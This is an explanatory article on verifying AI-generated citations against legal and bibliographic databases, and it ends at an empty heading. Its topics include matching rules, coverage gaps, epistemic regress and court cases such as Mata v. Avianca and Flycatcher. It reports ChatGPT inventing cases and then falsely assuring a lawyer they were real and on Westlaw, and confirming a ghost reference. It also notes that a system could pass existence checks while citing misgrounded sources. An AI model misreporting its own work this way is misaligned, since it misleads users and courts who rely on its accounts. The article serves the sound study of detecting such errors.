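# Checking AI claims against databases and citation records: what a lookup settles and what it leaves to the source

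## What does a lookup establish, and what does it take on trust?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text that contains factual claims and often citations to support them. Some of these citations are fabricated, meaning that the model gives a plausible author, title, journal and year, or a plausible case name and volume number, for a work that doesn't exist. Lawyers have filed fabricated citations in court, and researchers have published them in journals. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) cites an audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 of them in 2,810 biomedical papers.

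The usual way to check a model's claim or citation is to look it up. In a lookup, a person or a program searches for a matching record in a reference source, which is a source that exists apart from the model, such as a case-law database, a bibliographic index, a public register or a knowledge base (a structured store of facts). *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that, instead of relying on a model's answer, retrieves bibliographic details and compares them with an index of real publications.

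Strictly, a lookup establishes only whether the reference source returned a matching record, though people usually want to know something else.

### Five questions about one citation

Suppose a model writes: "A carrier that loses a parcel owes the sender its full value. *Harrow v. Pell*, 1 U.S. 200." The case is fictional. In an American legal citation, the first number is the volume, the letters identify the series of law reports (called the reporter), and the last number is the page where the decision begins. *Harrow v. Pell* should therefore begin on page 200 of volume 1 of the *United States Reports*. A reader who doubts the model's sentence can ask five questions about it.

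- Does the item exist? The reader needs a list of decisions complete enough that an absence means something. A lookup that goes no further is an existence check. Here the answer is no, because no decision has that citation.
- Is it the item named? If a decision did begin on page 200, the reader would have to compare its parties, court and year with those in the citation.
- Does it say what the model claims? For this the reader needs the text of the opinion and has to understand it. The comparison is a support check. A real authority that fails it is a misgrounded citation.
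- Is it still valid? A later court may have overruled the decision, or a legislature may have replaced the rule. A currency check needs a record of later events, which the opinion itself cannot contain.
- Is the claim true? What a carrier owes depends on the law that governs the particular parcel, including statutes, contracts and cases that the model never mentioned.

A citation that passes one check may still fail the next. The difference between support and truth is easy to see in medicine, where an article may exist, list the right names, state exactly what the model attributes to it, remain unretracted, and still be wrong. The librarian Aaron Tay (2025) makes a similar point about existence in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. He distinguishes real works from ghost references, which are references to non-existent works that circulate in reference lists and indexes, but his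 "existing" works include retracted papers and the output of paper mills, businesses that manufacture research articles for sale.

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson sort the errors they found in court filings into non-existent cases, case names that do not match the citation, wrong page references, altered quotations and misrepresented content. A database lookup can expose the first two, but checking for the others requires the text of the opinion. Of the five questions, then, a lookup alone addresses existence and identity. None of these error categories concerns currency or truth.

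A single wrong digit in a citation can keep a lookup from finding a real case. A brief in *Abbey v. United States*, written before language models were in wide use, cited *Vela v. City of Houston* at 216 F.3d 659, but the decision is at 276 F.3d 659. The lawyer presumably read the case, yet a search by the cited number would not lead to it, while a search by name would.

### The steps of a lookup

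A program first has to find the citation in running text and split it into fields. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes how CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions, does this. Given a sentence about the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the parser picks out "576 U.S. 644" and records its position. It converts "576 US 644" to the standard form and rejects "33 Umbrella 422", which looks like a citation but names no known reporter. Free Law Project built the parser after analysing more than 50 million citations and thinks it has every American reporter abbreviation. The service does not look up statutes or law-journal articles, so a filing whose only invented authority is a statute produces no warning.

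Academic references have no such fixed format. *Hallucination Detector* uses a language model, gpt-oss-20b, to split each one into title, authors, venue and year. So the check itself relies on a language model, and if that model garbles a title, the search looks for the wrong work.

A lookup also relies on the reference source's coverage. CourtListener's lookup runs against 18,119,492 citations. Crossref, which holds the metadata that publishers register for their works, covers over 140 million items, but Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, warns that it may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications. A real item missing from the reference source is a coverage gap, and a checker may not distinguish it from a fabrication. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a trial of a commercial checker built on CourtListener,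 in which real cases that had only a number from Westlaw, a subscription database, drew the same message as cases the reviewer had made up. CourtListener's service also looks up at most 250 citations per request and marks the rest "too many citations requested", so anyone who counts only the "not found" results will let those through unchecked.

Once the source has returned candidates, the program must decide whether one of them is the item in the citation. Abbonato's tool, also called CheckIfExist, compares titles by counting the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other, a count known as the Levenshtein distance. It divides the count by the length of the longer title and subtracts the result from one:

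similarity(a, b) = 1 − lev(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

Before comparing, the tool puts everything in lower case and removes spaces and punctuation. The imaginary titles "Aspirin is safe in pregnancy" and "Aspirin is unsafe in pregnancy" then have 24 and 26 letters, and two insertions turn the shorter into the longer, so their similarity is 1 − 2/26, or about 92%. The tool therefore needs other fields to tell them apart. When the titles agree by more than 80% but the authors by less than 90%, it subtracts half the percentage of authors it failed to match. If it finds half of the authors, the score drops from 92 to 92 − 0.5 × (100 − 50) = 67, and the tool takes off further points for each discrepancy it detects. Under the published procedure, it reports that a work exists if the best match scores above 50. Abbonato calibrated the thresholds and penalties on valid references and known fabrications,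 and a user who reads "exists" is relying on that calibration.

Any matching rule errs in one direction or the other. A strict rule rejects real works over small differences, as LawNext found when the checker marked *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Justice* invalid because of the abbreviations in its name. A loose rule matches invented references to real works with similar titles. Badalova and Mayr ran five tools on 104 references that they had verified by hand, 33 of them problematic in some way. CheckIfExist flagged 31 of the 33, but also 34 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 of the sound references but missed 15 of the problematic ones. The sample comes from three documents, and extraction errors and coverage gaps also affect the counts, so these figures can't be used to rank the matching rules.

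A citation can match more than one item. "1 H. 150" could refer to Handy's Ohio reports, the Hawaii reports or Hill's New York reports. CourtListener returns two decisions for it, *Louis v. Steamboat Buckeye* and *Fell v. Parke*, and the user has to choose between them.

Someone then has to read the record, which is easy to skip because the status code arrives first. CourtListener looks up a citation by volume, reporter and page, and returns the case name for the user to compare. An invented name attached to a real number will therefore return a "found" code, and only a reader or another program that compares the two names will catch the error. A reader can also check only what the copy contains. A pinpoint citation gives the exact page or paragraph of a passage, but free databases often lack the official page numbers. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 check citations with access to legal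 databases and the open web, it caught only 18.2% of wrong pinpoints, which they attributed to the missing page numbers rather than to the model.

The last step, usually unstated, is to infer from a failed lookup that the source does not exist. CourtListener's "not found" code means only that the citation was valid in form and that the service could not find it in CourtListener. Inferring that there is no such case is right for 1 U.S. 200 but would have been wrong for LawNext's Westlaw-only cases. Badalova and Mayr therefore advise against treating the output of any of their five tools as a final decision, and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates the excess of unmatched references over the rate before language models, without classifying any single reference.

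### Constitutive and reporting records

How far the user can rely on a record depends on how it relates to the fact in question. Some records, called constitutive records, create the fact they record. For example, a Digital Object Identifier (DOI) is a permanent code for a publication, and the entry in the DOI registry is what makes the code registered. The entry therefore can't be wrong about whether the code is registered.

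A reporting record describes something that exists independently of the record, so it can be wrong. For example, when Google Scholar's software finds a reference in a paper's bibliography but cannot locate the document, it may still create an entry, labelled as a citation and assembled from the way other papers cited the work. Such an entry is decent evidence that some papers list the work, but it doesn't establish that anybody wrote it. Tay describes an entry with 43 citations for a paper that does not exist.

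One entry can both establish a fact and report others. The DOI registry's entry makes the identifier registered, but the title and author names stored with it describe an article and may contain a misspelling. A published court opinion is a more important example. The court decides the case by issuing the opinion, and a database's copy reports that act, so if the copy differs from what the court issued, the copy is wrong. Vaquill's *Is CourtListener Reliable*, a software vendor's blog post and so a weak source, traces CourtListener's copies to court websites and to Harvard's scans of the bound volumes. According to the database's own documentation, which the post quotes, the website copies "do not have every page number and every citation". The opinion itself also reports events outside the courtroom, such as who lost the parcel.

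A lookup in a genuine constitutive record settles a fact that the record itself creates. With a reporting record, the checker still has to ask how the entry got there.

### The regress argument

A lookup shifts the reader's reliance from the model to a parser, an index, a matching rule and whoever entered the record. A sceptic can object that this is no improvement, because if the model needs checking, so does the database, and so does any second database used to confirm it. The reader must either keep checking for ever or accept some source unchecked, and a reader willing to accept an unchecked source could have accepted the model.

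The objection is a version of an old one. *Proto-Regress Argument Schemas* (2010) cites the example of the Roman poet Juvenal, who advised against hiring guards to watch an unfaithful wife because nobody could trust the guards either. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O’Neill (2002) accepts that the question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer. She argues that even elaborate safeguards against betrayal ultimately rest on trust, and that people need trust because every guarantee is incomplete.

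Philosophers treat the underlying problem as one about testimony, or what entitles a hearer to believe another's report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that the hearer must have positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable. Their opponents let the hearer believe by default unless something counts against the speaker. This dispute matters much less for citations from a language model, because there is evidence against the speaker. Liu and colleagues put about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free-tier ChatGPT models and found that GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its citations. Both camps would therefore want a positive reason before believing the model's next citation. A sceptic will add that Liu and colleagues got this figure by looking the citations up in CourtListener and Westlaw, so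 the evidence against the model already depends on trusting those databases.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes a layman, B, who relies on an expert, A, as having good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe that p. In Hardwig's view, B's reasons are about A and are not evidence for p. He argues that the case for p is no stronger after B learns that A has evidence. He also argues that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence, since nobody can establish a truth by investigating what other people believe about it.

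B may check up on A by asking a third person, C. This adds a step to the formula, and Hardwig comments that the layman has "only extended and refined this reliance". That roughly describes a lookup, with the reader as B, the database as C, and the court or study as A. Hardwig also observes that most footnotes are appeals to authority. On that view, a fabricated citation is an appeal to an authority that doesn't exist. An existence check can detect this, but it can't give the reader the evidence that A would have had.

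Readers generally can't avoid trusting others by collecting the evidence themselves, either. Hardwig's example is a physics article with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years gathering the data, and many of the authors would not know how a given number in the article came about. Hardwig argues that someone who insisted on checking everything alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

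The chain of checks has to stop somewhere, and where it stops is partly a decision. Karl Popper held that this is true even of experiments. In a passage reproduced in *quotes scientific methodology*, he writes that every test must end at some basic statement "which we decide to accept", and that logic never compels anyone to stop at that one. He thought investigators in practice stop at statements that are especially easy to test, because they are likely to agree on those, and carry on testing if they disagree. Critics have long complained that this rests science on convention. A database lookup is a stopping place of this kind. Two people who send the same query on the same day should get the same response, and courts or journals can agree to treat that response as final. Their agreement is a reason to stop arguing, but it does not make the record correct.

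### Four conditions under which moving trust is a gain

A lookup moves trust without removing it, and the regress argument is sound to that extent. But the sceptic's last step, from "you must stop unchecked somewhere" to "you might as well stop at the model", does not follow, because some stopping points can be better than others. Moving trust from a model to a reference source is a gain if the source is more reliable than the model on the question at hand, errs independently of the model, cannot be influenced by the party being checked, and has keepers who correct it in public.

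A source's reliability has to be judged separately for each question. CourtListener is far more reliable than a chatbot for checking whether a published federal decision exists, but it may not give the official page number of a quotation. A source that reliably shows whether a work exists may be of little use for checking whether the work supports a claim, because it may hold only titles.

People tend to overlook how much a lookup depends on the index's errors being independent of the model's. Suppose a model invents 7 citations in every 100, and an index wrongly reports a match for 2 in every 100 invented items. If the two kinds of error are independent, then of 10,000 citations, 700 are invented and 14 of those pass the lookup. Now suppose the model tends to reproduce ghost references that the index also lists, so that the index reports a match for half of the model's inventions. Then 350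 pass. The index may be just as accurate over its whole contents in both cases. Tay met this problem on a small scale when he asked the free version of ChatGPT to find a ghost reference. It said the paper was real and pointed to a journal page that had cited the ghost.

Ludwig Wittgenstein compares such a check to buying several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline. His principle is that "justification consists in appealing to something independent" (quoted in Hauptli, 2012, *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*). O'Neill extends the image to sources that borrow from one another. Bibliographic indexes also borrow. CheckIfExist adds up to 10 points to a reference's score when several of its three databases agree on the authors, but one of them, OpenAlex, draws part of its data from another, Crossref. When OpenAlex has taken a work's record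 from Crossref, the second confirmation is not fully independent, and a wrong author name in the Crossref record could earn the bonus.

The condition about influence has a parallel in Hardwig, who allows a layman to refuse to defer to an expert with an interest in the outcome or one acting in bad faith. He notes that such objections matter more to laymen than to the expert's peers, because peers can test the argument itself. Someone who looks up a record is in the layman's position, because they can't tell from the entry alone whether it was made honestly. They can, however, ask who is able to write to the source. A litigant can't add a decision to a court's official reports, but an author whose papers Google Scholar indexes can help to create an entry there by listing a work in a bibliography, although Tay suspects that several papers must list the work before an entry appears.

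Public correction answers the worry that the point where checking stops is arbitrary. O'Neill argues that people place trust well when they can trace a specific claim to a particular source and run some checks on that source. If a database shows where each record came from and its maintainers correct errors publicly, a user who doubts an entry can resume checking there, much as Popper's investigators resume testing when they disagree. Badalova and Mayr published their judgement on each reference, so anyone who thinks they misjudged one can argue the case. Completeness can also conflict with public access. Many American opinions are available only behind the paywalls of Westlaw or its competitor Lexis, so for those opinions the more complete source is one that a litigant without a subscription cannot consult.

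### Why overseers of AI want such a step

Someone who oversees an AI system is often in the position of Hardwig's layman, unable to judge the reasoning in an answer about, say, tax law or oncology. Hardwig concedes that a layman who asks the right questions might spot a few quacks, though only the more obvious ones. Whether a cited authority exists is one such question. Checking requires no knowledge of tax or oncology, and an invented authority is a good reason to distrust the rest of the answer. Existence checks also appeal to auditors because they run at scale, leave a log, and can be repeated by a second auditor. They seem to require no judgement.

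People made the judgements behind a lookup before it was run. Abbonato set the score above which a work counts as existing. Free Law Project decided which kinds of authority its service would look up. Whoever writes the audit procedure decides what follows from a "not found". An auditor who only reads the result accepts all of these decisions.

O'Neill's lectures, which concern schools, hospitals and police rather than software, describe how auditors tend to adopt performance indicators "chosen for ease of measurement and control", and how the institutions they audit then start trying to score well on them. If one examination board sets easier papers, schools have a reason to choose it even if its syllabus is worse. The share of a system's citations that pass an existence check is also easy to measure, but a system can score perfectly on it even if every citation is misgrounded.

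An auditor who also wants to check whether sources support the claims can hire readers or automate the reading. Liu and colleagues tested automation on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs into which they had inserted known errors. GPT-5, with search tools, caught every non-existent citation and 97.1% of the mismatched names, the errors that a database lookup can expose. It caught 84.0% of the misrepresentations of what a real case had held. An auditor who automates the reading this way is again trusting a language model. O'Neill prefers accountability to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence, which takes much more work than a query.

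## Why would a database search have caught the fabricated cases filed in court?

In the best-documented filings of invented cases, another party's lawyer or the judge exposed them by looking up the citations in a legal database and finding either nothing or a different case. The people who filed the invented cases had either not run that search or explained away the result.

### The filing in *Mata v. Avianca*

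Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had missed the time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air transport. On 1 March 2023, Mata's lawyers filed a response citing court decisions to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy pauses the time limit. Judge Castel wrote in *Mata v. Avianca* that ChatGPT had invented six of those decisions.

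A lawyer named Steven Schwartz had written the response. His firm's account with Fastcase, a legal research service, gave him limited access to federal cases, and he assumed that ChatGPT was a kind of "super search engine". He first told the chatbot to argue that the bankruptcy paused the time limit. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and "more cases", and the chatbot made them up. His colleague Peter LoDuca read the response for style and signed it under penalty of perjury without reading any of the cases.

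Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't locate most of the cases, and listed seven by name and citation. The court also searched and couldn't find several of them. In April it ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. He filed copies or excerpts of eight, including the text ChatGPT had produced for the six invented ones.

The best known of the six is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339, supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The citation is to the third series of the *Federal Reporter* (F.3d), which prints such courts' decisions, but the case printed there is *J.D. v. Azar*, from a different court. The opinion's docket number, the court's own file number, belonged to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that the decision was not authentic and that no party named Varghese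 had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010.

A hasty search could have passed two of the other citations. *Petersen v. Iran Air* was cited as 905 F. Supp. 2d 121, but a real decision, *United States v. ISS Marine Services*, begins on that page, so a program that looked up only the number would have reported a match. A search by name would have been misleading for *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, which the invented *Varghese* opinion cited, because the Supreme Court decided a real case of that name in 1996. The real case has a different citation and does not discuss the bankruptcy question.

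Schwartz testified that he had searched for *Varghese* and couldn't find it, and that he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to get. Neither explanation fits a citation to the *Federal Reporter*, because anyone with the volume can turn to the cited page. It is unclear from his testimony whether he searched before the first filing or only before he sent in the copies. Castel held that in either case Schwartz knew he couldn't find the full opinion, and that his silence about it was evidence of bad faith.

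In June 2023 Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He said the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it.

### Asking ChatGPT about its own citations

Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT answered that the cases were real and that he could find them on Westlaw, on LexisNexis and in the *Federal Reporter*. His first affidavit to the court suggested that these answers had reassured him. In his second, he swore that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion that the chatbot was unreliable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* quotes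 ChatGPT replying "Certainly!" when he asked it to show him the *Varghese* opinion.

A check is informative only to the extent that its result depends on whether the case is real. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 10 of 100 citations are invented. A chatbot asked about each one confirms all 90 real citations and 9 of the 10 invented ones. Of the 99 it confirms, 9 are invented, or about 9%, which is barely below the original 10% because the chatbot confirms almost every citation, real or not. A database search returns the right case for 88 of the 90 real citations and wrongly matches one of the invented ones. Of the 89 that pass, one is invented, or about 1%.

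The objection doesn't apply to every machine check. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 could use search tools to consult outside sources.

### Three rounds of AI review in *Flycatcher*

In June 2025 Steven Feldman, a lawyer defending a company called Affable Avenue in a trademark case, filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. Judge Failla recounted his explanation in *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC*. Feldman said he found cases through Google, ran arguments through vLex, a research platform with AI features, used Paxton AI to check the citations, and finally put the brief through AI again. He conceded that he had not fully checked the citations himself. A bar association library offered Westlaw and Lexis, but he said he'd had no time to go there.

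Feldman blamed the automated review for introducing the errors. Failla didn't believe him and concluded that he had generated the non-existent citations with AI and never verified them. The three rounds of review either missed 14 non-existent cases or added them.

Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, exposed the brief. He emailed Feldman a list of at least 13 cases that did not exist and 8 real ones that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. When Feldman failed to correct the brief, MacMull wrote to the court. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* credits the discovery to opposing counsel, but MacMull's client was also asking the court to dismiss the case.

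Feldman then made two errors that show the limits of a search. Replying to the court's order to explain himself, he attributed a sentence to *Mata* that is not in it. The citation would have passed an existence check because *Mata* is a real case. The court used Google to trace the sentence to an article about *Mata*. Later he cited a *Himmelstein v. Comcast* that did not exist and, when challenged, sent the court a Google Scholar screenshot to prove that it did. The screenshot showed a real case with a very similar name, but it had a different citation and concerned a different subject, credit reporting.

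In February 2026 Failla entered default judgment against Feldman's client, so the client lost without a ruling on its defence. She stressed that she objected to his refusal to verify and to come clean, and did not oppose using AI in legal research. In October, according to the National Law Review (2026), she ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for MacMull's fees and costs. Feldman had argued that MacMull's work was unnecessary, but Failla answered that courts depend on lawyers to point out other parties' false citations.

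### An English prosecutor's citation

Lawyers outside the United States have made the same mistake. In 2026 a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service cited a non-existent precedent to the High Court in England, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The *Guardian* understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search, according to a report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). If so, she may well have thought she was looking up the case. Search engines now show text written by a language model alongside links to documents, and only the documents are evidence that a case exists.

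In another High Court case, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) cites the *Guardian* for this case and for a Bureau of Investigative Journalism count of at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Some of these involved witness statements written with AI, which a search for precedents could not have caught. Barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases across the United Kingdom in October.

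### Why the search settles the question here

An existence check works unusually well on case law, partly because lawyers cite printed reporters by volume and page, and every page is already taken. Someone who looks up an invented citation to a printed reporter therefore usually finds a different case there, which is much stronger evidence than an empty result. The New York State Bar Association's *New York State Law Digest* (2026) notes that hallucinated citations lead to cases with different names, in different courts and on different topics, or to no case at all. This advantage disappears when the citation is only a database number. Two of the six invented decisions in *Mata* had only Westlaw numbers, so only someone with access to Westlaw could have looked them up by number.

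Courts also keep files on the decisions they issue, so if a database leaves room for doubt, somebody can ask the court, as happened with *Varghese*. LoDuca could attach an invented opinion to an affidavit, but he couldn't insert it at the cited location, page 1339 of volume 925.

Litigation also gives people a reason to look up the cited cases. Avianca stood to lose its motion if the bankruptcy cases were real, so its lawyers had a strong reason to read them. That incentive is weaker when nobody is arguing the other side, and it is missing while a judge is drafting a ruling. Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who keeps a public database of court decisions involving AI-fabricated material, lists an Indian case from January 2026 in which the judge had used AI and four authorities were fabricated.

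The search is also cheap. At two minutes a citation, checking the 60 cases in Feldman's brief would have taken two hours. At $575 an hour, the rate Failla accepted for MacMull, that would have cost $1,150, about 3% of what Feldman had to pay, although the award also covered work such as preparing the fee request.

Searching a legal database is different from asking an AI assistant sold by a database company. Many of these assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes its answer from documents retrieved by a search. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such legal tools. The retrieved documents may be genuine, but a model still writes the answer, so the reader has to open the case.

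### What counts as fabricated

Courts have had to distinguish fabricated citations from ordinary errors, and *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* (2026) gives an unusually careful definition of fabrication. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein fined a lawyer, Tricia Lindsay, $2,500 for fabricated citations in two briefs. In the extract quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, he counts a citation as fabricated if nobody can find the case by name, or if the case is not where the brief placed it and has nothing to do with the point it was cited for. The table applies his definition to citations from *Mata* and to some other common errors.

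| The citation | What a search shows | Fabricated under *Jimenez-Fogarty*? |
|---|---|---|
| *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339 | No case of that name, and another case at that place | Yes |
| *Zicherman*, 516 F.3d 1237 | A real case of that name elsewhere, unrelated to the point | Yes |
| A supporting case with a mistyped volume or page | The case turns up by name | No |
| A correct volume and page with the wrong case name | The case turns up by number | No |
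| A real case on the right topic, correctly cited, with its holding completely misdescribed | A full match | No |

In the second and third rows, the name leads to a real case but the number doesn't, so someone has to read the case to tell an invention from a typing error. A program that flags every mismatch between name and number will report more citations than Gorenstein would call fabricated. It will also miss the kind of citation in the last row, which he called "grossly misleading".

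Gorenstein left open whether the errors he excluded might also deserve sanctions. He wanted to isolate the citations that could only have been made up. He wrote that a manual check would "instantly" have shown the problem with those.

### How much of the recorded problem a search would have stopped

Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, which lists the Indian ruling, is the fullest record of these incidents. It held 149 cases in June 2025 (eDiscovery Today, *AI hallucination cases*, 2025). The version of 10 October 2026 held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American (Vaquill, 2026). Six weeks later the total was 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

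Charlotin counts court decisions, each of which may concern one or many invented citations. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material and the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing. He leaves out mere allegations, apart from some he includes at his discretion, and doesn't try to track every fake citation in court filings. Many entries record only a warning, and people representing themselves account for about 59% of the American entries in Vaquill's count, so the total is not a count of sanctions or of lawyers.

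Charlotin's database is a record of reported cases, and it has small flaws. It lists one Maryland dispute twice under the same date, with the defendant's name spelled two ways. In a Kansas entry, the court had not established that the brief contained hallucinations. That finding comes from a checking tool that Charlotin developed and offers to demonstrate to readers.

Charlotin sorts the errors by type, which allows a rough estimate of how many a search would have caught. The 50 entries dated 13 to 26 January 2026 contain 153 errors: 87 fabrications, 38 misrepresentations of a source, 26 false quotations and 2 citations of overturned cases. Three of the fabrications are not cases (two are legal rules and one is an exhibit or submission). A perfect search for cases would have caught the other 84, or 55% of all the errors. Two weeks is a small sample, but fabrications make up 57% of its errors,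 close to the 53% that the company LawDistrict found among 3,609 errors, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026).

The estimate is higher if we count the filers a search would have warned. Of the 50 entries, 47 (94%) include at least one fabricated case, and 27 contain only fabrications. In each of those 47, a search for every cited case should have revealed at least one that did not exist. A careful filer who discovers one invented case will presumably check the rest closely, though Schwartz did not when he couldn't find the *Varghese* opinion.

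### Why invented cases are over-represented

These shares cover only the errors that people caught. An error enters Charlotin's database only after somebody notices it, a court writes about it and he learns of the decision. Invented cases are easier to notice because a search can reveal that they don't exist. A misrepresented holding comes to light only if somebody reads the opinion and disagrees with the filer's account of it.

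If opponents and judges notice 80% of fabricated citations but only 20% of all other errors, the 87 fabrications in the January entries would represent about 109 in the underlying filings, and the 66 other errors would represent 330. Fabrications would then make up about a quarter of all errors, so a search could stop a smaller share of the total. Nobody knows the true detection rates, so the calculation shows only the direction of the bias and roughly how large it could be.

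Only 3 of the 50 entries contain no fabrication. Perhaps language models rarely misquote or misrepresent cases in a filing without also inventing some. Or an invented case may be what makes a judge suspicious enough to check everything else, so that filings without one go unnoticed. We can't tell from the database which explanation is right, because it includes only filings that someone challenged. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which covers incidents up to December 2025, also ranks fabricated citations first, but it too counts only incidents that were caught.

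The same caution applies to the recent fall in numbers. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". Part of the decline may be because some decisions are logged late. His total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, and at most 117 of those cases can be from the current quarter, so at least 33 must be from earlier quarters, whose counts are still growing. Courts may also be writing less about a problem that no longer surprises them. If models are inventing fewer cases, a search will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

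### What courts require of filers

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already covered invented cases in American federal courts. Anyone who files a paper, including a person without a lawyer, certifies after reasonable inquiry that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal claims. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court for New York held that lawyers must at the very least "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of, the legal authorities" they rely on. This requires more than checking that a case exists, since a lawyer who reads it should also notice if its holding differs from what the filing claims. Failla applied the rule to Feldman. Even if she had believed his whole account, he would have broken the rule by citing cases he had not read.

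Florida's amended rules made this duty explicit in 2026. UNC Law Library quotes them as requiring filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". How Florida's courts read "accurately cited" will determine whether it also covers what the case decided, which a lookup can't confirm.

Other courts have preferred to deal with individual offenders. Vaquill reports that the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a general certification rule on AI but declined to adopt one, while the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification duty on one sanctioned firm. Charlotin records a Georgia lawyer who must attach to every document a sworn statement that they have personally checked all citations and quotations. A Montana judge ordered a litigant to file hard-copy source documents for every authority cited.

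A certificate gives a court clear grounds to punish a filer who certifies falsely, and it may remind honest filers to search. But the court still relies on the filer's word. Lindsay told Gorenstein under oath that she typically compares case names and reporter citations with legal databases by hand, and he found that she obviously had not done so for these briefs. After his first order demanding an explanation, she filed an appeals court brief with two more fabricated citations. A requirement to supply copies is harder to meet with a promise alone, but the copies have to come from a source that the filer didn't write. When Castel's court demanded copies in *Mata*, it received six opinions written by ChatGPT.

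## What errors remain when the cited case is real?

A lawyer who gives the court a copy of every cited case has shown that the cases exist, but the brief may still put one case's name on another's reporter number, give the wrong page, misquote an opinion, or attribute to a court a holding (a ruling on a point of law) that it never made. A lookup by number can return "found" despite any of these errors. To catch them, the checker has to compare the brief with the record or the opinion, and a program can do only part of that comparison.

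### What each check requires

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) illustrate these errors with real court filings in *Who Checks the Citations?*. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* (2025), a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, a Pennsylvania case, with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal case from New York. Comparing years wouldn't have caught the error, because the date given for *Tinch* was only one day before *Dolberry*'s. The checker also needs the case name and court stored with the number. A program can compare these if it allows for typing errors such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, which appeared in a brief from before 2022. If the names differ by more than a typing error, someone has to look at both cases to work out which one the lawyer meant.

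To check a pinpoint citation, the checker needs a copy of the opinion that marks where each printed page begins in the reporter the brief cites. The Supreme Court decision at 549 U.S. 443 is also at 127 S. Ct. 1199, and the two reporters number their pages differently. After the first mention, lawyers often write only "Id. at 809", where "Id." means the source just cited, so a program must work out which case that is. A text search can find the right page for a quotation, but for a paraphrase someone has to decide which page contains the idea, and two careful lawyers might choose different pages.

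Misquotation is the easiest of these errors to check by machine, since it takes only the full text and a search function. Requiring an exact match is too strict, though, because lawyers mark legitimate changes with brackets and ellipses. Liu and colleagues did not count "fact checking" for "factchecking" as a clear error. A program can measure how far a quotation departs from the original, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. One brief had "jurisdiction over all" where the source has "jurisdiction of all", which is harmless. Dropping "not" is just as small a change, but it reverses the meaning. An accurate quotation can also mislead, for instance if it comes from a dissenting judge.

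Checking a holding usually means reading the whole opinion, because the brief paraphrases it and there is no exact phrase to search for. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) describes a brief that cited *United States v. Alvarez* for the rule that the First Amendment does not protect knowingly false statements. The lead opinion in *Alvarez* rejected the idea that false speech is presumptively unprotected. Anyone who reads the case can see that error, but other errors are matters of degree. A court may have mentioned a rule without needing it for the decision, or applied it to facts that only resemble the new ones, and lawyers routinely argue about whether such a case supports a proposition.

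### *Blackwell v. Eskin* in *Jakes v. Youngblood*

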